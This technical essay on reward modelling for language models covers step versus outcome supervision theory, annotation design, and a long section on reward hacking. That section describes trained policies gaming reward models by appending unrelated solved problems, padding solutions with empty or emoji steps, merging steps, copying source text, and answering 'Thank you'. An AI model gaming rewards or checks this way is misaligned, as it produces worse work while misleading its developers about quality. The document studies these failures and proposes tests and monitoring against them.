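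An inaccurate split can also be worse than no split. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B met every requirement for 83.0% of prompts with equal token weights, 85.2% with the discriminator and 70.4% with random weights. A discriminator trained on simpler annotations reached 85.0% on IFEval but did worse than equal weights on another test, IFBench.

Omissions remain hard to penalize at the token level. When a response had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:", the discriminator gave every token low relevance because no token contained the fault. Only the response-level part of the credit could penalize the missing "My".

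### Whether outcome data is harder to learn from

These experiments leave open whether response labels contain too little information or current methods use them badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) address this question mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider runs of $H$ steps, where at each step $h$ a policy takes an action $a_h$ in a state $s_h$. Step data records the reward $r^\star(s_h, a_h)$ for every step, while outcome data records only the total, $R = \sum_h r^\star(s_h, a_h)$.

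A fixed policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has generated $N$ independent runs. The learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and picks the candidate whose totals fit the data best:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

The theorem concerns how well $\hat r$ predicts the average total reward $J(\pi)$ of a different policy $\pi$. This depends on coverage, or how well the data represents what the new policy does. Write $d^\pi(s_h, a_h)$ for the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$ there. Coverage is the largest ratio between the two policies:

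$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s_h, a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error satisfies

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many runs, and keeping the error the same when runs are twice as long takes eight times as many. Methods that learn from step rewards depend on $C_{\text{sa}}$ too. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome data is no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$.

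This is surprising because a total describes a whole run, and a run's probability can differ enormously between policies. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two moves, the old policy chooses between them at random, and the new one always takes the first. If states don't record earlier moves, each of the new policy's moves is twice as likely as before, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. But its whole run is $2^{20}$ times as likely as before, or about a million times.

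The proof must handle the ambiguity shown in the Eiffel table, where errors of opposite sign cancel. When many runs pass through the same state, different beginnings combine with different endings. Their totals can all be right only if every beginning leading to that state has nearly the same error and every ending offsets it. A new policy that passes through the same states combines similar beginnings and endings, so its total is nearly right too.

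The guarantee therefore covers only the total reward, not how it is divided among the steps. If $\hat r$ rates every first step 2 too high and every second step 2 too low, every total is still correct. The theorem supports training a policy on outcome data, but it does not guarantee that the learned rewards can be used to locate a faulty step.

Jia and colleagues also studied rewards estimated by sampling continuations. They prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected outcome preserves the best policy. Rewarding each step by the expected outcome itself can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

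### What the theorem leaves out

Coverage is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to language models. A language model's state is usually the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and beginnings and endings don't recombine. In the 20-step example, $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure essentially reduces to whole-run coverage when DPO works on tokens. Their result is more useful in areas like robotics, where different paths can lead to the same position.

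The theory also covers only some kinds of label noise. The main theorem assumes exact total rewards. A version for preferences allows random choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but its error bound includes a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 400 when $V_{\max} = 3$. Neither version covers annotators who consistently overlook the same kind of error.

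The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards the developer cares about. Final-answer labels violate this assumption when a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step, like the solution containing "there are 2 days in a day". If such errors never change the answer, a model cannot learn to penalize them from any amount of outcome data.

The analysis also leaves out optimization, since it assumes the learner finds the best-fitting function however long that takes. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. A team that has to use those algorithms would still get that advantage.

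Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* by studying policies that gather new data as they learn. They proved a similar near-equivalence under good coverage, but also constructed two-step problems where it fails. With $d$ parameters and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough to learn a good policy from step rewards, while outcome rewards require a number of runs that grows exponentially in $d$. Fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can also fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would correct the reward model.

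### The practical case for step labels

Step labels help most when a faulty step has little effect on the outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner with only outcome labels can judge a step only by comparing outcomes when the step is right and when it is wrong. If solutions succeed 60% of the time with a correct step and 10% with a faulty one, a standard test would need about 11 solutions of each kind to detect the difference with 80% power. If the model usually repairs the fault, raising the second rate to 55%, the test would need about 1,500 of each, whereas an expert could identify the fault by reading a single solution.

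*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a more moderate gap for checking a chain of $n$ steps. Outcome labels require more examples by a factor on the order of $n/\ln n$, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, which allows for factors of this size. It also suggests that, for 20-step solutions, step labels save money only if labelling the steps costs less than about seven times as much as labelling the outcome. The estimate assumes that no step is redundant, and the paper treats outcome labels as equally efficient when nobody can verify this.

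Training on outcomes alone sometimes teaches a model to judge steps. An early example was Uesato's outcome reward model, whose predictions agreed more with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes when to expect this in models that write out their reasoning before predicting an outcome. The prediction must be difficult enough to require checking, the trained model must predict outcomes accurately, and the correctness of the steps must largely determine the outcome. Arithmetic word problems often meet the last condition, but Olympiad problems often don't, because many right answers come with faulty reasoning.

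Lightman's controlled experiment, which changed only the labels, is still the most direct evidence for step labels. Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this finding, but it means better algorithms could narrow the gap.

### When inferred credit is enough

Inferred credit is a reasonable first choice when the aim is to train a better policy or rank responses, a large set of response labels already exists, and good and bad passages occur in many different combinations. Yin and colleagues' experiments fit this description. Inferred credit is a poor choice when the reward model has to show users or annotators where an error is, or when faulty parts often appear in responses with good outcomes, because the labels don't contain the information needed in those cases.

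Some checks need no new annotation. A developer can train the same reward model twice with different random seeds and compare the credits each assigns. If both models rank the responses the same way but credit different sentences, the data hasn't determined how to divide the credit within a response. The developer can also train one policy on the dense rewards and another on their total, given at the end of the response. If the policies perform equally well, the finer placement adds nothing. Another control is to shuffle the credits within each response. Useful credits should do clearly better than shuffled ones.

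Checking the credits themselves requires some human labels. A few hundred responses with careful span or step labels may be enough if annotators have access to the facts and the developer keeps these responses out of training. The sample should include responses with good outcomes and faulty parts, because inferred credit is most likely to fail there. Let $F$ be the faulty units in a response, $G$ the sound ones, and $c_u$ the credit for unit $u$. The share of pairs in the right order is

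$$A = \frac{1}{|F|\,|G|}\sum_{f \in F}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbb{1}[c_f < c_g]$$

$A$, averaged over responses that contain both kinds of unit, is about 0.5 for random credits and 1 for perfect ones. Comparing units only within a response matters because a model could otherwise score well just by recognizing bad responses. If a solution is labelled only up to its first error, the sum should leave out the later steps.

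The developer should also calculate $A$ for simple rules, such as blaming the last sentence or the longest one, and for a second annotator's labels. If the inferred credits barely beat the simple rules, they mostly reflect position or length. If they do almost as well as the second annotator's labels, paying for more labels of the same kind will probably add little.

Suppose 200 responses have five sentences each, one of them faulty, and the faulty sentence gets the lowest inferred credit in half of the responses. Guessing would find it 20% of the time, and the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so the credits clearly contain information. In the other half, though, a sound sentence gets the lowest credit. A policy may still learn from such noisy credits because training averages over many responses, but a tool that highlights errors for readers would need much more accurate ones. Omissions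 need a separate check of the whole response.

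## Testing for reward hacking at each unit

A reward model may locate errors well in existing responses and still be a poor target for training, because training will change the policy's responses in ways that raise the score. If this leads to reward hacking, the cause may be the unit of feedback, wrong scores for the units, or a rule for combining scores that favors worse text even when every score is right.

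To tell these faults apart, a developer can imagine that a careful expert labels every unit the policy writes. If the trick would no longer raise the reward with these labels, the reward model was at fault. If it still would, but combining the same labels differently would stop it, the combining rule was at fault. If the labels don't record the problem, the unit is at fault. For example, no way of combining sentence labels for the Eiffel answer can penalize the missing reason.

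### How annotators' tastes become a policy's habits

Reward hacking was first a problem of whole-response rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual pattern, overoptimization. Early in training, a higher score generally means a better answer. Later, the policy moves towards kinds of text rare in the reward model's training data, and the score can keep rising while quality falls. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites studies from 2020, 2022 and 2023 in which stronger optimization made performance worse.

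Developers still plan around reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used a preference-based reward only in the last 400 steps, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. It also selected the 66,000 training pairs for its helpfulness model so that preferred and rejected texts had similar lengths overall.

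Length matters because annotators tend to prefer longer responses. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models with DPO on MultiPref, using 30,847 individual judgments from 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. DPO raised the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 for one with 8 billion.

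A longer answer is sometimes better, so these figures don't prove reward hacking. Ferrara and colleagues therefore measured how well each model's implicit rewards predicted people's choices on new pairs. Accuracy was higher on pairs that differed in length than on pairs that didn't, by 13 points for the small model and 9 points for the large one. The models had evidently learned to use length as a cue.

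The same test revealed a preference for formatting that counting formatted answers would have missed. Annotators favored responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favored long responses. The small model's share of formatted answers rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the margin of error, but its implicit rewards were 7 points more accurate on pairs that differed in formatting.

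Training can also turn a mild preference among annotators into something the model does almost every time. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored names coded as female and names coded as Black. Before DPO, the small model signed with each kind of name about half the time. Afterwards, it used female-coded names 96% of the time and Black-coded names 99% of the time. This follows from the DPO derivation, in which the ideal policy multiplies the odds of using a feature by $e^{c/\beta}$ if the feature adds $c$ to the reward. A response with a bonus of 1 wins 73% of otherwise equal comparisons, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the same bonus multiplies the odds of using the feature by about 22,000.

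BA-DPO, the method that gives the paper its name, estimates the bias of each annotator during training. Let $\delta$ be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $b_k$ be the bias of annotator $k$ towards it. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big] + b_k\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\Big)$$

Part of each choice can then be explained by $b_k$ instead of by a change in the policy. Including $b_k$ removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favored names and about half of the added length. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that preferences alone can't distinguish a quality people value from a bias they all share, because both predict the same choices, so a developer has to decide whether length counts as quality before calling longer answers a hack.

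Correcting one bias can strengthen another. When the researchers applied an existing length correction at its published strength, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them now contained Markdown.

### Fooling a verdict on the whole solution

Rahman and colleagues trained PRMs on voted step labels, then used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the simplest version, the PRM checked a solution step by step and then gave a single yes-or-no verdict, which was the only reward.

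The policy soon learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. With two of the three reward models, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same thing happened at about step 400 with the third, an outcome model that gave a verdict without labelling solution steps.

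An expert would have rejected these solutions, so the problem came from the reward models rather than the unit of feedback. Rahman and colleagues fixed it by rewarding only responses with exactly one final answer and nothing after it. With this rule, training with the best PRM raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known final answers.

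Checking each step improved the PRM's verdicts, even though the step labels weren't part of the reward. On three of the benchmarks, average accuracy was 41.1% when the PRM explained its check of each step before giving a verdict, 34.0% when it labelled the steps without explanations, and 33.5% when it gave only a verdict.

A whole-response reward can fail even when it doesn't come from a reward model. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding solutions that agreed with the most common of 16 sampled answers. After about 150 training steps, the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

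### When extra steps raise the reward

The researchers then made step labels part of the reward. If the PRM marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct and gives the solution a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Suppose a solution has five steps, four of them correct, and the verdict is positive. The reward is 0.32 + 0.6 = 0.92. If the policy splits the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones and leaves the faulty step unchanged, 19 of 20 steps are correct and the reward rises by 0.06 to 0.98, although the answer is no better.

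GRPO can make this small gain count as much as solving the problem. Suppose three of four sampled solutions get 0.92 and the padded one gets 0.98. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the padded solution gets a credit of +1.73. The only correct solution in a group of four would get the same credit if right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.

The policy learned to pad its solutions. At training step 80, it solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, including nine for two conversions that had previously taken two. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. The averaging caused the padding, and an expert's labels wouldn't have prevented it, because the extra steps were mostly correct.

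Adding up step scores creates an even stronger incentive for reward hacking. In an early experiment in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%. When they also added the PRM's score for every step, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing, and eventually steps that contained just one word or an emoji.

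This happened because the PRM gave high scores to some nearly empty steps, such as 0.93 for one containing just "Solve", and summing the scores let them accumulate without limit. A better PRM would have given the emoji a low score, but it might still have scored a repeated true statement highly unless its labels also recorded progress.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trick, in which policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward subtracts 0.3 when a model repeats steps without reaching the exact answer.

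*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in models that write critiques. The researchers first rewarded a model for the share of a human critic's points that it also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, since an extra one could raise the reward but never lower it. They then switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes points the human didn't make, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct judgments fell.

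### When fewer steps raise the reward

Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps can have the opposite effect. Another of Rahman and colleagues' rewards gives each step of a solution with $K$ steps $+1/K$ if it is correct and $-1/K$ if not. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step.

The division does this together with a later calculation. Suppose two solutions are fully correct, one with a single step and the other with nine. The single step gets 1 and each of the nine gets 1/9, so each solution totals 1. The method then subtracts the mean reward of all ten steps, 0.2, from each step. The credit at the start of a solution is the sum of its steps' adjusted rewards, which is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the short solution and 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8 for the long one. (A final rescaling doesn't change the signs.) Training therefore discourages the long solution, even though it is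 fully correct, because the model split it into more steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw the same collapse when they subtracted an average reward as a baseline at every step. Their model ended up writing one extremely long step, which leaves a PRM with no separate steps to score. They avoided this by calculating the baseline over tokens and using a fixed maximum length. Expert labels would not have prevented the collapse in either study.

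### Using step labels selectively

In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, a reward that used step labels more cautiously produced the highest accuracy. The verdict on the whole solution sets the solution's credit. Positive credit goes only to steps the PRM marked correct, negative credit goes only to steps it marked faulty, and all other steps get zero. Because the labels only determine where credit goes, extra correct steps can't raise the solution's reward.

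Average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 41.2% for the reward that divides by step count. The difference is modest, and two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so it may not hold up in a larger test.

This method is also vulnerable to padding. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM detected few of the errors in long solutions, so most steps in a bad solution went unpenalized. The problem here was the reward model, since an expert would have marked the errors.

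### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, as developers often do when they use a PRM to choose among finished solutions. The table compares three rules for combining step scores. The original solution has one bad step.

| Rule | Original: 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | Six harmless steps added, 0.9 each | One harmless remark, 0.9, and no solution |
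|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Padding raises the sum and the average but leaves the minimum unchanged. However, a model can raise the average and the minimum by writing almost nothing.

The rule also affects which steps get the credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. If step $w$ has the lowest score, $r_w$, Cheng and colleagues instead give step $t$ the return

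$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one are also penalized because they led to it, and later steps receive no reward or penalty. In practice, the researchers used a smooth version of this rule that gives low scores most of the weight.

One test used a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K. In one sampled solution, three steps of general discussion scored well, while several of the steps that worked on the problem contained errors and scored badly. Summing the scores made the discussion more likely and the work less likely, so the policy learned to talk about problems without solving them. Training with summed scores collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

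With the minimum, training on the PRM alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on known final answers, and it needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But these scores come from the best saved versions, and training with the minimum also failed around step 270. The policy began answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

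Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design, because it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. The unit also contributes, because "Thank you" contains no mathematical error and a solution the model never wrote has no step to label. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, though most of that gain came from one 40-question test. On two other base models, combining the rewards beat the better of the two used alone by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

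### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

For mathematics, code and logic problems, DeepSeek used programs that check final answers, run code against tests and verify the format, rather than learned reward models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

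*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes DeepSeek's report, adds that the company tried process reward models early on and abandoned them. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also considered reward hacking inevitable once a model supplied the step rewards.

Steps are hard to define and judge, which is a real objection to using them as the unit of feedback. Reward hacking is an objection to learned rewards in general, and DeepSeek also raised it against models that score whole solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) blurs this distinction when it rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on verified answers. That resistance comes from checking the answer rather than from scoring the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues' outcome model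 scored whole solutions without access to the correct answers, and their policy learned to exploit it as well.

DeepSeek's reasons come from experience during development rather than a published comparison of rewards. Later experiments suggest PRMs can be useful in training if developers limit what the policy can gain from them. But those experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer and ran for hundreds of steps, while DeepSeek trained an early version of its model for 10,400 steps. *Reward Under Attack* notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of PRMs much less than those of models that score whole responses.

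### Bonuses for clean segments

The best evidence about segments comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained models with Fine-Grained RLHF, using separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. They then repeated the training, leaving out one reward at a time, to see what each contributed. The same reward models produced the scores in the last three columns.

| Rewards used in training | Average length | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
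|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 97 | 51% | 74% | 0.07 |
| All three | 102 | 52% | 83% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 25% | 77% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 78 | 72% | 64% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 57% | 80% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages into its answers, and average length rose from 102 to 179. Copied text is usually true and often covers missing information, so it scored well on the two remaining rewards. But the answers became less like the human-written ones, and their score on Rouge, which measures word overlap, fell from 44.3 to 38.5.

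The factuality column shows why developers should look at totals as well as shares. The share of sentences classified as factual fell from 83% to 77%, but the policy probably earned more factuality reward per answer. Each sentence gets +1 if the model classifies it as factual and −1 if not, so the average reward per sentence fell from 0.65 to 0.54. If sentences stayed the same length, each answer had 76% more of them, and the total factuality reward per answer rose by almost half.

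A fixed bonus of $b$ for each clean segment gives the policy an incentive to write more segments, because $m$ clean segments earn $bm$. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, a relevant and true sentence earned at least 0.8, while the completeness reward came only once per answer. Only the relevance model discouraged the policy from adding unnecessary true sentences. Expert labels for factuality would not have removed the incentive, because the copied sentences were mostly true.

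With the factuality reward removed, the policy answered questions directly, without using the passages, and made up more facts. Without the completeness reward, answers were short and mostly accurate but left out relevant information. These results come from a 2023 study of one dataset and one small model, so they are better evidence about the incentives than about how large the effects would be today.

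### Rewarding the change in a whole-text score

A developer can avoid rewarding the number of segments by scoring the whole text after each segment and using the change in score as the reward, as Wu and colleagues did in their toxicity experiment. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the difference between the last score and the first. Their question-answering experiment in the same study used fixed bonuses instead.

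Suppose the Eiffel answer scores 0.6 after three sentences and 0.7 after the fourth. The fourth sentence earns the difference, 0.1. If the model splits that sentence in two and the answer scores 0.64 after the first half, the halves earn 0.04 and 0.06, which still total 0.1. A repeated sentence that leaves the whole-text score unchanged earns nothing. Under a fixed bonus of 0.8 per clean sentence, however, splitting the fourth sentence would earn another 0.8.

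Gao and colleagues fixed their step rewards with a related method. Each step receives its PRM score minus the next step's score, and the last step receives only the reward for a right answer. From any earlier step onwards, the process rewards add up to that step's score, so later padding adds nothing. Accuracy on MATH recovered from 11.2% to 30.7%. They also tried subtracting a threshold from each score and setting any positive result to zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a penalty. Using both methods prevented the damage and reached 31.4%, but rewarding right answers alone reached 30.6%, so the PRM added little for this small model.

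Telescoping protects only against changes in the number of segments. If the whole-text score favors length or formatting, the policy will exploit that bias just as it would with a single final reward. The intermediate scores must also be reliable, but ordinary reward models often score unfinished responses inaccurately. The developer also has to check later calculations, because steps such as subtracting a mean from every segment's reward make the total depend on the number of segments again.

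Human span or sentence labels don't provide a whole-text score, so a developer who has them needs another safeguard. One option is to penalize faults without rewarding clean text. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does this for agents by penalizing steps that run the same command for the third time in a row, do nothing except wait, or contain no action. Other steps get no bonus from these rules, so the agent gains nothing by adding them. But an empty response has no faults to penalize, so this approach also needs a separate reward for completing the task. For prose, that means judging whether the response is complete.

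### What is unknown about edit pairs

There is much less evidence about reward hacking with edit pairs than with steps. The main experiments on edits measured win rates, hallucinations, benchmark scores or the amount of further editing. They weren't designed to test whether a policy had learned an editor's habits without learning to fix the faults. Misra and colleagues did see models repeat text up to the length limit after DPO on edits, but that may have been a failure of the training method.

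The risk is plausible because the two texts in an edit pair differ in few ways, so anything editors do routinely can become a strong cue. If most edits add missing information, the preferred text is usually longer, and a model can learn to favor length. It can learn to say less if most edits instead delete doubtful claims.

Before training, builders can use length alone, and then formatting alone, to guess which text in each pair is the edited one. If either gives accuracy far above 50%, a model could use that feature as a shortcut. After training, builders can test the model on pairs where the editor's usual change makes the answer worse. For example, they might take a correct answer about the Eiffel Tower and write a longer version with the date changed from 1889 to 1899. A model that prefers the longer version has learned to favor length over accuracy.

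### Testing a reward before training

Gao and colleagues used an easy test that works for any unit. They made correct solutions worse by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step in the middle, or repeating the last sentence many times. They then calculated the reward for each version. The summed PRM scores were higher for the versions with nonsense or repeated steps than for the originals. Two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length, also failed in some cases. With enough copies of the last sentence, the damaged solution scored higher than the original under both.

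A team can add tricks from other experiments to its tests. It can split each step in two, merge all the steps into one, append an unrelated solved problem, copy in a source passage, or replace the whole answer with "Thank you". None of these changes should raise the reward. For a reward based on preferences, the team can add headings or padding to the rejected answer and check whether it then scores higher than the preferred one.

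When a change raises the reward, the team should have a person label the altered text, then recalculate the reward from those labels. If the gain disappears, the reward model needs better training data, preferably including examples of that change. If the gain remains, the team has to change how it combines the labels or add a label for whatever the existing labels miss, because more annotation under the same scheme won't help.

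These tests cover only the tricks someone has thought of. A policy may find others during training, so the team also needs to monitor the training.

### What to monitor during training

Length is the simplest warning sign, and the team should record it at every training step, separately for responses judged right and wrong. In a run by Cheng and colleagues that combined right-answer rewards with doubled process rewards, wrong answers were long and repetitive for some time without doing any harm. At step 361, answers judged correct started to become repetitive too, and by step 365 training had collapsed. An average over all responses could have hidden the change, and versions saved every 50 steps would probably have missed its start.

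The team should also track the number of segments and the length of each one. A rising count suggests padding, as in the solution that grew from 19 steps to 39. A count that falls towards one while the text stays long suggests that the policy is merging steps. The team should track the total reward from each component too, because the total factuality reward can rise while the share of factual sentences falls.

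Repetition is worth measuring separately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score for generated text of 11.5 before training, 13.6 after training on rubric scores, and 7.5 after training with the paper's own method, which includes comparisons between responses. The rubric-trained model also inserted stray symbols into its stories, which a count of repeated phrases wouldn't detect, so someone should regularly read a few of the highest-scoring responses. Adding a repetition detector to the reward is less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive answers no reward, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

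The team also needs human judgments that it never uses for training, because none of these measures shows whether the responses are getting better. At regular intervals, annotators can compare the current policy's responses with the starting model's on the same new prompts, without knowing which is which. If the reward keeps rising while the policy's win rate levels off or falls, the team should go back to an earlier version of the policy.

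Annotators may share the preferences that distorted the training data, so some comparisons should use responses of similar length and formatting. Annotators should also answer narrower questions, such as whether a response contains a false statement or omits something the user asked for. A model judge is a weaker substitute for human annotators. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with the larger model, the judge's scores ranked the training methods in order of answer length.

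Human checks are also less sensitive than the automatic measures. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 points, so a small decline will be hard to see in a single check. Reusing the same prompts makes a gradual decline easier to notice, as long as the team keeps them out of training.

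## Running a pilot and setting the annotation budget

Labeling time and error rates depend on the task, the annotators and the interface, so a team has to measure both on its own data before committing a large budget. Published figures can suggest which units to try. In a pilot, annotators label a small set of responses using two or three units of feedback, and the team trains a small model on each kind of label.

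### Listing the faults

The team starts by reading some of its model's responses and writing down the faults it wants to remove. For each fault, it asks whether two informed people would point to the same place in the text. The answers help the team choose which units to test.

| Fault | Can annotators point to it? | Unit to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Yes, if they have a source | Sentence, or an edit if they know the right date |
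| Wrong line in a calculation | Yes | Step, up to the first error |
| Wasted search by an agent | Yes, after reading the later steps | Step, with a separate label for progress |
| Missing reason | No | Whole response, with a checklist |
| Cold tone | Sometimes | Whole response |

If most of the important faults can't be tied to a specific part of the text, the team can skip the pilot and compare whole responses. Otherwise, the pilot should include whole-response comparison, since that is the usual alternative. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of span marking that a pilot could also test. Annotators could read one response instead of two, mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about, or omit their reasons and leave the rewriting model to infer what was wrong.

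### Labelling the same items at each unit

The same annotators should label the same items at every unit. Otherwise, a difference between units may only reflect stricter annotators or harder items. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news articles that trigger readers' cognitive biases, used this design. Two annotators judged whether each of nine kinds of trigger occurred anywhere in an article, then marked the passages. Over 50 articles, average kappa was 0.53 for whole articles, and the average overlap score for spans was 0.50.

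Those two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that agreement was similar. A team can make its own figures comparable by converting the finer labels into coarser ones. It counts a response as faulty if an annotator marked any span in it, then calculates kappa both for these derived labels and for the direct judgments of whole responses.

People who have just marked every error in a response will read it faster the second time and may judge it differently. Half of the annotators should start with one unit and half with the other, with a gap before they switch, and the team should compare only the times from first readings.

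The measured difference in speed between protocols also depends on how a team summarizes annotation times. In a study by Kocmi and colleagues, the span-marking protocol ESA was 23% faster than MQM by the median of all annotators' pooled times, but 32% faster by the average of each annotator's median. Medians are useful for comparing protocols because a long break barely affects them, but a budget should use the mean paid time, including any paid breaks. Annotators also got about 0.2 seconds faster with each segment they completed, so a short pilot will probably overstate the long-run cost.

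A pilot also needs enough items. For two annotators and two equally common labels, the standard error of kappa is about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of the $n$ items on which they agree. With 100 items and a kappa of 0.47, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 either way. At the 419 seconds per comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues recorded, those 100 items would take two people 23 hours in total. A pilot on tasks this slow makes sense only if the main dataset will cost several times as much.

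### Measuring agreement on free spans

Kappa needs a fixed list of items that both annotators label. When annotators choose their own boundaries, there is no such list, because nobody can count the spans that both decided not to mark. The most common substitute is F1. If $A$ and $B$ are what the two annotators marked,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The result depends on what the team counts. Suppose one annotator marks "1899" in the Eiffel answer and another marks "opened in 1899".

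| What counts as a match | Calculation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical spans | No match | 0 |
| Shared characters | 2 × 4 / (4 + 14) | 0.44 |
| Shared words | 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) | 0.50 |
| Spans that overlap at all | 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) | 1 |

An F1 score is nearly meaningless without its matching rule, because papers count matches differently. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes exact matching as the usual practice. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, allowed boundaries to differ by up to four characters. *MQM Re-Annotation* counted shared characters and gave half a point when the two annotators marked the same character but disagreed about the error's severity.

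F1 also needs a rule for responses that neither annotator marks, since the formula then gives zero divided by zero. Scoring these responses as 1 raises the average sharply if most responses are clean. Pooling the marks from all responses before calculating F1 avoids the problem.

Whether F1 needs a correction for chance depends on how much text people mark. Let $a$ be the number of words both annotators mark, $b$ and $c$ the numbers only one of them marks, and $d$ the number neither marks. Treating every word as an item gives

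$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

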